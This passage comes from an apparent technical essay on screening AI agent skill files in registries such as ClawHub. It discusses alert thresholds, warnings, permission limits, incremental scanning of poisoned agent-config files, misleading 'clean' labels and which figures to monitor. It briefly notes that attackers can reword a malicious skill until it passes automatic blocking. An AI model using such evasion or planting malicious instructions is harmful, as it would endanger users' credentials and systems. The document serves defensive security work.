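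A temporary hold is less disruptive than a permanent block. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) calculate how long a company should wait after an intrusion signal before acting against a user. They argue that acting on every signal is too expensive when hackers are rare, and that ignoring all signals makes the detector useless. In their simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than acting after a fixed number of signals.

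Unlike an intruder, an unchanged skill file produces no new evidence while the company waits, so holding a new skill for a week helps only if somebody examines it or reports arrive from elsewhere. A company can often tolerate the delay, especially if it already has a skill that does the same job.

Warnings need nearly the same precision as blocks if users respond to all of them alike. Suppose half of users cancel the installation whenever they see a warning. The warning then prevents half the harm of malicious skills and does half the harm of wrongly blocking harmless ones, so the ratio of L to C stays the same. The required precision falls only if users can tell correct alerts from false ones. With a ratio of 10, if 60% of users reject malicious skills and 10% reject harmless ones, the required precision drops from 9.1% to 1.6%, ignoring the time spent reading. A warning should therefore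 show the matched line and explain what it does. For example, "This skill downloads and runs a program from gauges.example" gives the canoe club a specific claim to check, unlike "high risk".

Reducing a skill's permissions can limit harm even when nobody knows whether an alert is right. An agent could let river-levels contact only the gauge company's servers and read only its own key, and the skill would still work. Such limits depend on the program that runs the skill, and Xiong and Zhang note that the same skill can have different powers on different systems. Limiting permissions also doesn't stop an attack that misuses a permission the skill needs. For example, an email skill must be able to send email, so to guard against a malicious one, the agent would have to ask the user to confirm each new recipient.

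Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, model the detector's settings and the response to its alarms as a joint decision. A threshold chosen for sending skills to a review queue therefore shouldn't be reused for blocking them automatically.

*Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) argues that ordinary cost calculations are incomplete because hackers change their methods in response to a company's defences. If a registry blocks uploads instantly, an attacker can reword a skill until it passes. Detailed explanations of why a skill was blocked make this easier, but honest authors need them to appeal. OpenClaw lets publishers download the stored scan results for a blocked version, which is probably a fair compromise as long as the registry doesn't rely on secret patterns.

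### Scanning only new or changed files

Repeated scans of the same files produce the same false alarms. A scanner can avoid this by recording a hash of each approved file and checking only new or changed files.

Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a small test of this method. The company's agent runs on a schedule with real credentials and automatically reads instruction files in the code repositories it downloads. The scanner covers 116 instruction and configuration files in 43 repositories. On its first run, it flagged three files, all of them the company's own security scripts. Rescanning every file daily would have produced about 1,100 false alarms a year. The alerts stopped after the company approved the three files.

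The scanner also caught all ten attacks that the team planted. Because the team wrote both the rules and the attacks, the result is weak evidence of recall on real attacks. Even if the attacks had been independent of the rules, ten out of ten would be compatible with a true recall of about 74%.

Scanning only new or changed files can improve precision as well as reduce work. An attack has to arrive in one of these files, so skipping the unchanged ones raises the base rate of new attacks among the files scanned. If five of 116 files change in a day, scanning only those five makes that base rate about 23 times as high as scanning all 116.

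Workloft acknowledges that if a file is already malicious when the scanner records its first hash, the scanner will treat it as approved. Someone should therefore read the initial files, or at least those that can run commands or reach credentials. When a rule is added or corrected, the scanner should also run it once on every old file.

A registry would save less than Workloft did. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) finds that most of the software-engineering skills collected from ClawHub never had a second version, so most reviews of such skills are first-time checks. A few skills had more than 20 versions, some without substantive changes, and comparing files would let reviewers skip the unchanged files.

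### Cheap rules and false reassurance

The best argument for using rules as a first filter is that they save money and time. Hou and Yang's first stage scanned 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer and passed only 6,871 to language models. They estimate that the whole process costs $297, compared with $496 for running one model on every skill. Rules save more when the later checks are slow. The language-model stage of Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline takes an average of 156 seconds per skill on eight powerful processors, not counting the sandbox. At that rate, checking all of ClawHub's March listings one at a time would take about 1,130 hours, while checking only the 1,720 that static rules flag would take about 75.

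However, saving $199 is a weak reason to miss attacks. Language models are now cheap enough that a registry can often have one read every new skill and keep the rules for jobs they do well, such as recognising known malicious addresses, flagging suspicious lines for reviewers, and prioritising skills for an expensive sandbox.

A clean result can also make people careless. Suppose nobody installs a skill that ClawHub's static rules flag, and malicious skills are otherwise as popular as harmless ones. The rules would prevent 12.6% of malicious installations. But if a "clean" badge led people to install 15% more of the remaining skills, there would be slightly more malicious installations than with no scanner. Nobody has measured how badges affect ClawHub's users.

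The wording of results can also mislead users. ClawHub may tell them that "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean", although antivirus products are poorly suited to judging written instructions. When it has no vendor counts, it displays "No VirusTotal findings", which a user could easily mistake for a clean result. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show missing results as unknown and say whether a status comes from an automated scan or a human review. A more accurate label would be "No known malicious files found; nobody has reviewed the instructions".

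### Figures to monitor after deployment

An operator can check whether each response is still worthwhile by tracking a few figures:

| Figure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that reviewers confirm, by rule and response, with malicious and review-worthy skills counted separately | A rule no longer justifies the action it triggers |
| New alerts per week, hours spent on them and age of the oldest unread alert | The queue is growing faster than people can read it |
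| Attacks that outsiders report after a clean scan, and the stage that missed each one | A first stage is discarding attacks |
| Malicious skills in a monthly random sample of unflagged ones | The scanner is missing attacks that outsiders haven't found |
| Share of blocks that reviewers reverse, from appeals and from a random recheck | Honest authors are losing access, including those who never appeal |
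| Share of users who continue after a warning, for malicious and harmless skills | Users are ignoring warnings or can't tell which ones are right |
| Share of skills with a missing, failed or outdated scan | Unchecked skills are passing as clean |

Random sampling takes time to show that few unflagged skills are malicious. If reviewers read 300 unflagged skills in a month and find no malicious ones, up to 1% of unflagged skills could still be malicious. After a year of such results, that upper limit would fall to about 0.08%, provided the registry had not changed much.

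Operators should record the scanner version and threshold alongside each figure, since an update can change every figure. If a rule's precision falls below C/(C + L) for the action it triggers, they can switch to an action with a lower C, such as a review instead of a block. They should first rule out bad luck, because a rule that exactly meets a 9.1% requirement still has about a 6% chance of producing 30 false alarms in a row.
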